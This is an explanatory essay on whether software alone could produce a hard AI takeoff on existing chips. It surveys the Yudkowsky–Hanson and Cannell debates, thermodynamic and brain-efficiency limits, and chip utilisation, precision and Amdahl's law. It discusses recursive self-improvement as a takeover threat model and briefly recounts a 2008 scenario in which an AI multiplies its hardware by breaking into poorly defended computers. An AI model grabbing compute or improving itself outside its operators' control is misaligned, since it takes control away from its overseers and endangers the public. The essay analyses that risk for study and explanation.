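# Whether software could improve enough for a hard takeoff on the hardware it runs on

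## What a hard takeoff demands of software

A hard takeoff, also called "foom", is a rise from roughly human-level artificial intelligence (AI) to AI far beyond any human within days, weeks or months. Most writers on the subject expect that a hard takeoff, if it comes, would result from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. A soft takeoff would cover the same range over years or decades, according to *AI Takeoff*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki.

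An AI could improve itself by improving its hardware or its software. Designing a chip, manufacturing it and filling a building with it takes at least months and usually years, so a jump in capability that takes a week has to come almost entirely from software that gets far more out of existing hardware. Several people have tried to estimate how much room for improvement software has.

Researchers count an AI system's computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of that year, took perhaps 1e25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten, so four OOM is a factor of 10,000. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level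 of performance. If a new training method matches an old model with a quarter of the FLOP, efficiency has risen fourfold. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, relative to some starting date. A laboratory that makes that fourfold improvement on the same chips has four times the effective compute. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, similarly measures AI labour as the compute devoted to AI research times the efficiency of the AI that runs on it.

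### The argument for an explosion

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord spells out the repetition that Good left implicit: a first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker. The argument doesn't establish whether a round takes an afternoon or a decade, or whether the tenth round gains as much as the first.

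Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, held a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. He expected some AI to make a fast, local jump in capability, over weeks or even hours rather than years or decades. After this jump, the AI would quickly produce technology that would otherwise take humans decades. *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a mechanism that relies mainly on software: once AIs can improve themselves strongly and sustainably, cascades of improvement drive their growth "to near the limits of their current hardware".

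As part of his argument for a fast takeoff, he measured time in sequential processor operations. A 2 GHz processor performs about 1e15 of these in a week and about 1e19 in a century, so the range from a week to a century spans four orders of magnitude, which he called a narrow window. This is suggestive at best, because the number of operations a processor can perform in a given time doesn't show how many an improvement requires.

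The other part is what happens to growth when research speeds up further research. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, started with bonds. Someone who buys one bond and spends the interest earns only slightly more each year, while reinvesting the interest produces exponential growth. He then supposed that chip speeds double after every eighteen months of research, and that the researchers run on the chips. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the second nine, and the third four and a half, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast. Physics would end the series, and he granted that a loop whose returns are flat or bounded can stall indefinitely. But he thought a real loop would either die out or grow explosively, because only a finely tuned law of diminishing returns could keep it in between.

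### Why the burden falls on software

Cannell, who writes as an engineer with years of work in GPU programming and neuroscience behind him, thinks a fast foom "possible but unlikely". His essay contains a piece of accounting that is useful whichever side one takes. Intelligence, he writes, depends on something like the smaller of two products:

- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules
- intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per dollar × dollars

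The first factor in each line describes the software, measured by how much capability a program extracts from each operation. Cannell uses "intelligence" to mean the capacity to steer the world, which he would measure by how much an agent's possible actions determine what it later observes. FLOP per joule and FLOP per dollar measure how much arithmetic the hardware performs for a given amount of electricity or money. Joules and dollars are the budget. There are two products because either energy or money can run out first and set the limit.

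A takeoff that lasts one week has to run on chips that already exist, so FLOP per joule and FLOP per dollar stay roughly where they were. Cannell puts the lead time for new GPUs, the processors on which most large models run, at months or years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, likewise describes manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Programs seldom reach a chip's peak speed, so software can raise these hardware factors somewhat by increasing utilisation, the share of peak speed that programs do reach.

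That leaves the budget, which in practice means getting more chips. A model trained on one of the world's largest clusters cannot rent or hack its way to a cluster many orders of magnitude larger, because there probably isn't one, and Cannell adds that operators monitor systems of this size extensively anyway. By his figures, the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs in 2023, perhaps a tenth of them could be rented, and renting all the flagship GPUs together would have cost over a million dollars an hour. Frontier systems no longer start small, as the AI did in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario. He imagined an AI that improves itself slowly on a thousand processors, then multiplies its hardware several thousandfold by breaking into poorly defended computers on the internet or renting a bigger cloud.

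The world's stock of chips has grown a great deal since then, but so have the largest clusters, and the possible gain depends on the ratio between them. An AI trained on one per cent of the world's chips would gain two OOM if it captured all the rest. That assumes training spread across the planet works about as well as training in one building. Cannell estimates that without efficient distributed training, the usable computation would fall by a factor of 10 to 100, which could cancel the gain entirely. A developer could also move its own chips from serving customers to research, but if research already had a tenth of them, this would yield a one-time tenfold gain.

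So in a takeoff that lasts a week, nearly all of the improvement beyond the first order of magnitude or two has to come from intelligence per FLOP. Chan and colleagues point out that this factor also has the fastest feedback loop, because a developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately. Over a year or two, the developer also receives chips that it ordered long before, so the takeoff no longer has to depend on software alone.

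### From speed to doublings

There is no agreed figure for the distance between human-level and far superhuman AI. Cannell writes of "many" OOM, and illustrates the distance as the step from one human's capability to that of human civilisation. Four OOM is a reasonable working figure. Cannell put the gap between the GPU machine in his home and the largest supercomputers of 2023 at not quite four OOM, so a four-OOM improvement in software would let the home machine do the supercomputer's work.

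The base-2 logarithm of 10,000 is 13.3, so effective compute has to double 13.3 times. If the doublings spread evenly over a week, each takes 12.6 hours. If they spread over a year, each takes about 27 days. Other combinations follow in the same way:

| Total improvement | Doublings | Over a week | Over a month | Over a year | Over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOM (100×) | 6.6 | 25 hours | 4.5 days | 55 days | 110 days |
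| 4 OOM (10,000×) | 13.3 | 12.6 hours | 2.3 days | 27 days | 55 days |
| 6 OOM (1,000,000×) | 19.9 | 8.4 hours | 1.5 days | 18 days | 37 days |

The choice of four OOM affects the required pace less than the choice of time period does. Requiring six OOM instead of two triples the pace, while allowing a week instead of a year multiplies it by 52.

Evenly spaced doublings don't quite fit the hypothesis, because a takeoff is supposed to speed up as it goes. Suppose instead that each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's example of researchers on their own chips. The first doubling can then take half of the total time, three and a half days of the week or six months of the year, which is much longer than even spacing allows. But the thirteenth and last doubling has to finish in a little over a minute in the one-week case, and in about an hour in the one-year case. Whether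 a human or machine can find, build and test an improvement in that time depends on how long one pass round the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time.

A more basic doubt about counting doublings is that effective compute measures a quantity of thinking, and better thinking may not be equivalent to more of it. Ord calls growth in efficiency alone a "labour explosion", and he treats models of it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research effort to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky made a stronger version of the point in 2008, writing that a chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's cranial capacity but still cannot do in four years what a human does in one. If minds differ in that way, a few design changes might achieve what the table counts as many doublings. Cannell thinks that intelligence consumes computation in predictable ways and that progress is largely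 smooth, in which case the table is a fair guide. The count of four OOM is closer to Cannell's view, so it may overestimate what a takeoff needs if Yudkowsky is right.

### Two standards under one name

Much of the recent research uses a milder standard of three or ten years of ordinary AI progress within a single year. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated probabilities for those two outcomes in 2025. How this standard compares with four OOM depends on how much progress an ordinary year brings. If, to use a round number, better algorithms triple efficiency each year, three years of progress is a factor of 27, or 1.4 OOM, and efficiency would have to double every 77 days to fit that into one year. Ten years of progress is a factor of about 59,000, or 4.8 OOM, which would require a doubling every 23 days.

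On that assumption, making ten years of software progress in one year is slightly harder than gaining four OOM in a year. The doublings still come more than forty times more slowly than in the one-week takeoff. But an ordinary year also brings more and better chips. If these contribute another factor of three a year, and software has to make up for them because hardware is fixed, three years of progress requires 2.9 OOM from software and ten years requires 9.5. So "ten years in one" is a moderate claim if it refers only to software progress, and an extreme one if it includes hardware progress too.

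The labels make this worse because writers define them differently. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post, sets out the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, in which a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A six-month takeoff is moderate for Bostrom but hard by the definition at the head of this section. The camps also overlap. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the AI researcher Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side, but he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

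Cannell argues against the strict version. He defines foom as a gain of orders of magnitude in "only days or hours", which he finds improbable. Yudkowsky asserted the strict version, but he wrote in 2008 that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if such an AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. That is a real difference in danger, but by replying this way Hanson conceded that the slower process could happen.

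Chan and colleagues argue that the milder version is possible. They define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of advances "into months or less". The case they work out assumes full automation of AI research, favourable returns and no other bottleneck. In that case, the pace of progress reaches ten times today's within about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's rate then takes about five weeks. An argument that rules out doublings every twelve hours may not rule this out. Chan and colleagues can accept everything Cannell writes about the lead times of chips, and they make the same point themselves. They would still have to settle with him how many orders of magnitude of improvement better software can get from existing chips, and how soon.

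## How much computation physics allows

Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy that a conventional computer loses with each operation. Yudkowsky and Cannell both used that minimum in their arguments about takeoff, but their estimates of how close the human brain comes to it differed by nearly five orders of magnitude. If the brain wastes almost all of its energy, machines could become far more efficient than brains, and hardware could keep improving long after AI reaches human level. There is much less room for improvement if the brain is already close to the minimum. The minimum limits FLOP per joule, one of the hardware factors in Cannell's accounting, and affects the software factor only indirectly.

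### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has two possible physical states, and resetting it to 0, whatever it held, leaves only one. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin), so the reset lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, which at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

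At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, kT ln 2 comes to 2.9e-21 joules. One joule pays for at most about 3e20 erasures.

The limit applies only to steps that lose information, such as replacing two numbers with their sum, since many pairs of numbers have the same sum. Flipping a 0 to a 1 loses no information, because flipping it again restores the original.

### From erasures to operations

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from the research group Forethought, converts erasures into FLOP. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and returns 8, so it erases 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to 10 erasures per operation. At 3e20 erasures per joule, that allows 3e19 FLOP per joule. Chips in March 2025 achieved about 1e13, so the gap is a factor of about three million, or 6.5 OOM.

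Nobody knows how to build a chip close to 3e19. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates how efficient chips could become using CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all processors. The paper adds up the least energy that each component needs, including the wires, and arrives at 4.7e15 operations per joule, about 200 times better than the microprocessors of the time. Forethought, which credits the estimate to the research institute Epoch, counts it as 2 OOM of improvement within the current paradigm.

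The CMOS ceiling is measured in 4-bit operations, which take less energy than the 8-bit operations used for Landauer's limit. Even without correcting for this difference, the CMOS ceiling is almost four orders of magnitude below Landauer's limit. So chipmakers could gain about 2 of the 6.5 orders of magnitude with the technology they already use, and the rest would require a different kind of device.

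Reversible computing could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit, because a reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards and so has nothing to erase. According to Cannell, the machine would have to store its intermediate results or undo them one by one, which takes memory and time. It would also accumulate errors, because it lacks the erasing and rewriting that clean up noise at every step in a conventional chip. Correcting those errors would require erasing bits.

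The parts are a problem too. Light can carry signals with very little loss, but its wavelength is about a thousand times that of the electrons in a chip, so optical parts are too bulky for the short connections that fill most of the chip. Superconducting wires have to stay very cold. Cannell didn't rule out such machines in the long run, but he described the field as essentially one researcher, Mike Frank, and some graduate students.

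### Wires, heat and memory

Arithmetic accounts for only part of the energy a large model uses. The chip also has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training), and sending a bit along an ordinary wire loses energy with every millimetre. In his essay *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell puts the loss at about 1e-19 joules per bit per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules (1 fJ = 1e-15 joules) per bit per millimetre.

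The memory of a large GPU is about 3 cm from the processor. Reading the 1e15 bits of a brain-sized network once over that distance uses 3 kilojoules, so reading them a hundred times a second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids this energy use because each synapse, the junction between two neurons, both stores a weight and applies it. Only the neurons' outputs have to travel, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than weights.

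GPU programmers reduce memory traffic by fetching a weight once and using it for many inputs. This works well when many copies of a model run side by side, so GPUs are better suited to running many AIs than a single very fast one. Cannell estimated that a GPU of 2021 could match the brain's operations per second but had less than a thousandth of its memory. Holding one brain-sized network would take about a thousand GPUs, which could then run about a thousand copies at the brain's speed. More GPUs would allow more copies but wouldn't make any of them think faster. He grants that training is different, because a language model takes in text in parallel, 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than a person reads.

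Clock speed also trades off against memory size. Cannell puts both the brain's memory traffic and that of the fastest memory inside a GPU at about 1e14 bytes per second. At that rate, a machine can go through 1e14 bytes once a second, as the brain does, or 1e8 bytes a million times a second, as the GPU does. He thinks the large, slow memory suits a learning machine better, because such a machine must at least store what it has experienced.

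Heat limits how small and how fast a machine can be. If an engineer shrinks a brain to a tenth of its radius and keeps all the parts, the wires are a tenth as long and lose a tenth as much energy, but the synapses lose as much as before. The surface area shrinks to a hundredth, so each square centimetre has to shed between 10 and 100 times as much heat. Running faster also produces more heat. A brain-like machine that uses 10 watts at a thousand cycles a second would use 10 megawatts at a billion.

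Cannell expressed some of these loads as the temperature a machine would reach if it could lose heat only by radiation. One commenter objected that blood and heat sinks carry heat away by contact, and that engineers can use a much colder coolant than blood. Cannell replied that cooling also takes energy and that his main claims didn't depend on this part. The objection seems to make the heat limit depend on how much money engineers can spend on cooling, at least for machines that can be larger than a brain.

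### Is the brain near the limit?

Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* quotes the passage that started the dispute. In it, Yudkowsky estimated that the brain is about 500,000 times less efficient than thermodynamics allows at its temperature. That is 5.7 orders of magnitude, which both sides round to six. His reason was that neurons must pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of fibre before they can fire again. He took this as one of several signs that biology is not very efficient and that an AI could need far less computation than a brain does.

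Cannell thinks the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a conventional machine of its size. He argues that erasing a bit takes as little as kT ln 2, Landauer's limit, only if the erasure is extremely slow or fails half the time. The chance that thermal noise flips a bit is about exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At room temperature, an E of 0.1 electronvolts (eV; 1 eV is 1.6e-19 joules) gives an error rate of about 2 per cent, and 1 eV gives about two errors in 1e17. Cannell therefore estimates that erasing a bit quickly and reliably takes around 1 eV, about fifty times Landauer's limit of 0.018 eV.

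Cannell then estimates how much energy a synapse needs. A synapse multiplies an incoming signal by its weight, and it represents both as amounts of electric charge instead of digits. If N charged particles carry the signal, random noise adds an error of roughly the square root of N, so the number of distinguishable levels also grows as the square root of N. Each extra bit of precision doubles the number of levels and so requires four times as many particles. Eight bits requires 2 to the power 16, or about 65,000, which he rounds up to 100,000. At 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication uses about 1e-15 joules.

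Cannell points out that the particle count roughly matches estimates of how many ions cross the receiving membrane when a real synapse transmits. The brain has about 2e14 synapses, each active about once every two seconds, and he estimates that together they perform 1e14 to 1e15 operations per second. The minimum power for these operations is 0.1 to 1 watt.

Wiring needs about as much power. Cannell puts the total length of the brain's fibres at 1e9 metres, or 1e18 nanometres, and the average traffic at 10 bits per second. At 1e-19 joules per bit per nanometre, the wiring uses 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if a higher error rate is acceptable.

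Together, synapses and wiring need at least 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell allows about 10 watts for the whole brain, which is 5 to 50 times that minimum. If the brain uses 20 watts, as his critics assume, the range is 10 to 100 times. His claim that the brain is within one order of magnitude of the minimum therefore holds only towards the upper end of his ranges for the minimum. The claim also depends on synapses having eight bits of precision. Cannell cites measurements of about five bits in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, and a five-bit synapse would need 64 times fewer particles. He answers that synapses vary in precision and that the most precise ones dominate the total.

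He thinks the brain's efficiency matters for takeoff because it determines how much hardware can still improve once AI matches the brain. If six orders of magnitude remain, hardware could keep improving at the usual pace for perhaps two more decades, and an intelligence explosion might compress that progress into a short time. If only about one remains, most of the possible improvement will already have happened by the time AI reaches the brain's level.

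### What the critics found

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, impressed by the argument and puzzled that so few people discussed it, offered a $250 prize for checking its technical claims. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports more than a hundred comments and names Ege Erdil, Steven Byrnes and the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil and spxtr as winners.

Before the contest, one critic divided the brain's 20 watts by Landauer's minimum and then by the number of synapses. The critic found that each synapse would have to erase about 600 kilobytes per second, and called this unreasonable. That figure is too low, and correcting it strengthens the critic's objection. Twenty watts is enough for 7e21 erasures per second, not 1e21. Divided among 2e14 synapses, that is 35 million bits each, or about 4 megabytes per second. It is hard to believe that a synapse discards that much data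 while firing once every two seconds. Cannell replied that the brain spends its energy on reliability, precision and wiring. Assuming 1 eV per bit reduces the figure, but only to about 80 kilobytes per second.

DaemonicSigil disputed that energy requirement for erasing a bit. A bit may need 1 eV to hold it in place, DaemonicSigil argued, but the machine can recover part of this energy when it erases the bit. DaemonicSigil noted that Frank makes the same point in a paper Cannell had cited, and later calculated that reliable erasure can use not much more than kT ln 2. Cannell replied that conventional chips turn all of the energy into heat, and that recovering it is already a form of partly reversible computing.

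DaemonicSigil also saw no reason why the multiplication has to be analog. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers discards at most 16 bits, which dissipates about 0.3 eV at Landauer's limit, against more than 6,000 eV for Cannell's synapse. Cannell replied that even a minimal digital multiplier contains about 10,000 transistors and 100,000 short segments of wire, so it uses similar or more energy than an analog one and takes up much more space. The exchange helps explain why he and Forethought see such different amounts of headroom. Forethought counts ten erasures per operation, while Cannell counts the energy lost in every segment of wire in a real circuit.

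The longest argument was about those wires. Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, each of which copies a bit to the next and dissipates the energy of an erasure. Byrnes rejected this picture because when a chip raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the whole wire rises together, so there are no separate bits to copy or erase. He thinks real chips lose so much energy in their wires because designers find it convenient to run them at the same voltage as the transistors, which need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, although 0.3 millivolts would be enough for the wires. The loss grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose about three million times as much energy as they would at 0.3 millivolts.

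spxtr, a physicist who works in nanoelectronics, offered a counterexample. A signal of 1 watt at 5 GHz enters 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable, and a little over 0.9 watts turns into heat on the way. What comes out is still strong enough, compared with the thermal noise, to carry about 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the 10 fJ that Cannell had given as the lowest practical value. Cannell answered that the actual power consumption of coaxial links falls within his range, and that for thick wires the tiles should be as long as the distance an electron travels between collisions. Erdil found the agreement between Cannell's numbers and real wires too close for coincidence, but he suspected that the model gets the right answer for the wrong reason.

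The counterexample is convincing about fundamental physics, because a real cable with a loss far below the supposed minimum shows that physics doesn't impose that minimum. It doesn't show that anyone can build a chip with billions of such wires. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reaches a similar conclusion. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, now thought the tile model "likely invalid" but still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

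Much of the original disagreement goes away once it is clear which kind of machine the brain is being compared with. The brain uses 20 watts to perform 1e14 to 1e15 operations per second, or 2e-14 to 2e-13 joules per operation. That is between 700,000 and 7 million times Forethought's minimum of ten erasures, so Yudkowsky's half a million was about right for the best machine that physics permits. It is only 20 to 200 times Cannell's minimum for a machine made of noisy analog parts. Cannell said he had always meant conventional computers, but conceded that he sometimes forgot to say so.

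| Machine | Energy per operation | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit, ten erasures per 8-bit operation | 2.9e-20 J | 3e19 |
| Best possible CMOS chip, 4-bit operations | 2e-16 J | 4.7e15 |
| Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit analog synapse | 1e-15 J | 1e15 |
| Human brain at 20 W | 2e-14 to 2e-13 J | 5e12 to 5e13 |
| AI chips in March 2025 | 1e-13 J | 1e13 |

### Operations per joule and operations per task

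Even if Cannell is right about conventional hardware, this implies less about a hard takeoff than it may seem. As one of his critics pointed out, an AI cannot change a chip's thermodynamic efficiency by rewriting the code that runs on it. Exploiting either the six orders of magnitude that Yudkowsky saw or the one or two that Cannell allows would require new hardware. The dispute therefore matters mainly for a takeoff that lasts long enough for factories to make new chips.

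Energy may not be the scarce resource. Byrnes observed that an AI could use about 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the power of a human brain, and its electricity would still cost less per hour than his local minimum wage. Cannell agreed that the supply of GPUs was by far the tighter constraint. He also expects AI to outcompete people mainly through scale, speed and sheer power, not energy efficiency.

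More importantly, a limit on the energy per operation doesn't determine how many operations a task takes. For example, a person needs about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers on paper, and by Cannell's count the brain performs something like 1e16 synaptic operations in that time. A processor multiplies them in one instruction. The synapses may be nearly as energy-efficient as physics allows, but the brain is still extremely wasteful at this task. Cannell accepts this for arithmetic and limits his claim about the brain's circuits to tasks that evolution selected for, such as vision.

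Thermodynamics cannot settle whether reasoning and research are more like vision or more like multiplication. A comment under *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* makes a related objection, using a distinction from Joe Carlsmith, who had estimated how much computation it would take to match the brain. Carlsmith's figures describe what a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms, which can be much more than the thinking itself requires. Another comment in the debate compared the brain to a gas. Simulating the particles in a box might take 1e15 FLOP per second, but that doesn't mean the gas is performing 1e15 useful operations.

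By the table's estimates, AI chips already perform about as many operations per joule as the brain does. Yet brains use orders of magnitude less energy to learn and adapt over a lifetime than AI systems do, according to *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues, 2026). If both are roughly right, most of the difference must come from moving data and from the number of operations the AI systems carry out. Better software can reduce both the data movement and the number of operations on existing chips.

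Cannell argues that evolution shaped the brain's synapses and its learning rules over the same period, so if it brought the synapses close to their limit, it probably did well on the learning rules too. This removes some of the support for Yudkowsky's view, since he had cited wasteful neurons as evidence that the brain's algorithms are wasteful as well. But it is fairly weak evidence that the learning rules are good, because evolution could improve a synapse in small steps that each saved energy, while a much better learning algorithm might be many steps away from anything a brain could use. One critic gave the example of methods that need a thousand sequential steps, which are too slow for neurons but easy for a chip. Cannell calls his case about software "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware, and rests it largely on his record of predicting how deep learning would develop.

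## How much faster the same chip can run the same model

The simplest way to get more out of a chip is to rewrite the code that runs the model. The new code does the same arithmetic on the same weights and gives the same answers sooner. An AI could make such changes quickly because it can test each one in minutes by checking the output and timing the run. Better learning methods, which reach the same ability with less arithmetic, are a separate source of improvement.

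### Peak speed and memory

A chip would reach its peak speed if all its arithmetic circuits worked in every cycle. Nvidia's H100, a GPU used for many large models, has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that training Meta's largest model on up to 16,000 of these GPUs achieved 38 to 43 per cent of this peak.

A program running at 40 per cent of the chip's peak throughput would run 2.5 times faster (1/0.4) at full peak. No rewrite could make it faster than that while performing the same operations at the same precision. This gain is 0.4 OOM, a tenth of the four OOM used here as the working figure for a hard takeoff. The achievable gain is smaller in practice, partly because a busy chip slows down to stay within its power limit. If the best achievable utilisation is 80 per cent, the program could become at most twice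 as fast.

Much of the missing 60 per cent is time in which the circuits wait for data. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, described this with a model that has two limits. One is the peak speed, and the other is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can fetch from its memory. If a program performs I operations for each byte it fetches, then

speed ≤ the smaller of (peak speed) and (I × memory bandwidth)

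On a graph, the speed limit rises in a straight line with I, the number of operations per byte fetched, and then goes flat, which gives the roofline model its name. The H100 can do 989 trillion operations and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the line goes flat at about 295 operations per byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte than that gains nothing from faster arithmetic.

Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 137 billion operations. If the two matrices and their product each move between memory and processor only once, the chip transfers about 100 million bytes. It then performs over 1,300 operations per byte, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast the program runs. Training consists largely of multiplications like this one.

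When an H100 generates text for a single user, it reaches only a third of one per cent of its peak speed. For each new piece of text, it fetches every two-byte weight from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. It fetches 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it performs 3.35 trillion operations per second. Operators recover much of the lost speed by using each fetch for many users at once, which raises total output up to a hundredfold with a hundred users.

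The GPU also has to fetch each conversation's stored data separately, so text generation tends to stay further below the chip's peak speed than training does. A service running at 10 per cent of peak could become at most ten times faster, and limited memory bandwidth rules out much of that gain. AIs doing research in a takeoff would work by generating text, so there may be more room to speed them up than to speed up the training of their successors.

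### Fewer bits and fewer weights

A developer can also raise the peak by using less precise numbers. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit rate. An 8-bit number also takes half as many bytes to fetch, so both limits in the roofline model double.

Using fewer bits for each number means rounding it more coarsely. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256 and four bits 16. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes doing most of the heavy arithmetic of training in 8 bits. In trials, the model's prediction error stayed within 0.25 per cent of that of a more precise run. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) reports using 4 bits for most of a 12-billion-weight model, with the most sensitive layers kept at higher precision. The model scored 62.58 per cent on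 a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62 per cent for an 8-bit version.

So training a model at low precision from the start can reduce its quality very little. Rounding a finished model is riskier. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that rounding does more damage the more text the model has trained on.

Software can't add a number format that the chip's circuits don't support. The H100 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, though Nvidia's next generation has them. Lower precision can therefore double a given chip's peak speed once or twice, and developers who already train in 8 bits have used the first doubling.

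In a sparse model, many weights are zero, so the chip can skip the multiplications that involve them. Skipping is worthwhile only if the zeros follow a regular pattern, because otherwise the chip loses time finding the remaining weights. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2020 have twice the peak speed when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) removed half the weights of a 175-billion-weight model with almost no loss of accuracy, but the loss was larger with the two-in-four pattern. Sparsity suits finished models better than training, because early in training nobody knows which weights the model can do without.

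Specification sheets often print a peak speed that is double the ordinary one, but a chip can reach it only if the developer deletes half the model's weights. A program running at 40 per cent of the ordinary peak can become at most 2.5 times faster if the developer keeps all the weights. Measured against the doubled figure, the same program is at 20 per cent of the peak and appears to have a factor of five left.

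### Amdahl's law

Most improvements speed up only part of a program. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how much this limits the total. Suppose a program takes one hour, and an engineer makes a fraction p of that time s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − p hours and the improved part takes p/s, so

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a program takes one hour and the part that takes up half that time becomes ten times faster, the new time is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 hours, so the program runs only about 1.8 times faster. Even if the improved part took no time at all, the program would run only twice as fast.

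A speedup of 10,000 therefore requires improvements that reach at least 99.99 per cent of the running time. Any step an engineer overlooks, such as loading data or saving results, soon takes up most of the running time. The law applies to organisations as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's AI systems began producing so much code that human review became the bottleneck.

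### Sixty thousand times faster than Python

Much larger speedups than these exist. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, multiplied two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on one 18-core computer, first with a plain Python program and then with six increasingly tuned versions.

| Version | Running time | Speedup over Python | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 7 hours | 1 | under 0.001% |
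| Java | 40 minutes | 11 | 0.01% |
| C | 9 minutes | 47 | 0.03% |
| C on all cores | 70 seconds | 366 | 0.24% |
| Matrices split into small blocks | 3.8 seconds | 6,727 | 4.3% |
| Several numbers per instruction | 1.1 seconds | 23,224 | 15% |
| Instructions chosen by hand for the chip | 0.41 seconds | 62,806 | 40% |

The total speedup is 4.8 OOM, more than the working figure for a whole takeoff. The largest single step after the switch to C came from splitting the matrices into blocks that fit in the processor's small, fast memory, which reduces the waiting that the roofline model describes. But the result doesn't carry over to AI, because the tuned version ended at 40 per cent of peak (last column), about where Meta's training run already was, and from there only a further 2.5-fold speedup is possible.

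Python was also an unusually poor baseline. PyPy is a project that builds a faster version of the language. Its *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) calls matrix multiplication a problem for which Python is "completely unsuited" and warns that such comparisons exaggerate. AI researchers do write in Python, but their programs use libraries that specialists have tuned for years to do the heavy arithmetic.

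In a smaller example, a large speedup probably came more from a slow starting point than from a better method. *A Modified Strassen Algorithm to Accelerate Numpy Large Matrix Multiplication* reports code that multiplies large matrices of integers 8 to 30 times faster than NumPy, Python's standard library for such work. It reports no such advantage for matrices of floating-point numbers, the kind that AI uses. The code relies on Volker Strassen's method, which splits matrices into blocks and replaces eight block multiplications with seven. One round of this saves at most an eighth of the multiplications, so an eightfold gain would take about sixteen rounds, enough to cut a matrix with 65,536 rows into single numbers. The savings in arithmetic therefore can't explain the speedup. The code is probably faster on integers because NumPy multiplies them with a plain loop, while it passes floating-point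 matrices to a tuned library.

### Code that experts have already tuned

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve started from much better code. The system uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) reports that it made a kernel (a small program that carries out one operation on a chip) used in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster on average. This cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

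If speeding up the kernel by 23 per cent reduced total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken about 5 per cent of that time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5 per cent. In other trials, AlphaEvolve sped up a widely used kernel for attention, the operation that relates words in a text to one another, by about 32 per cent. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity.

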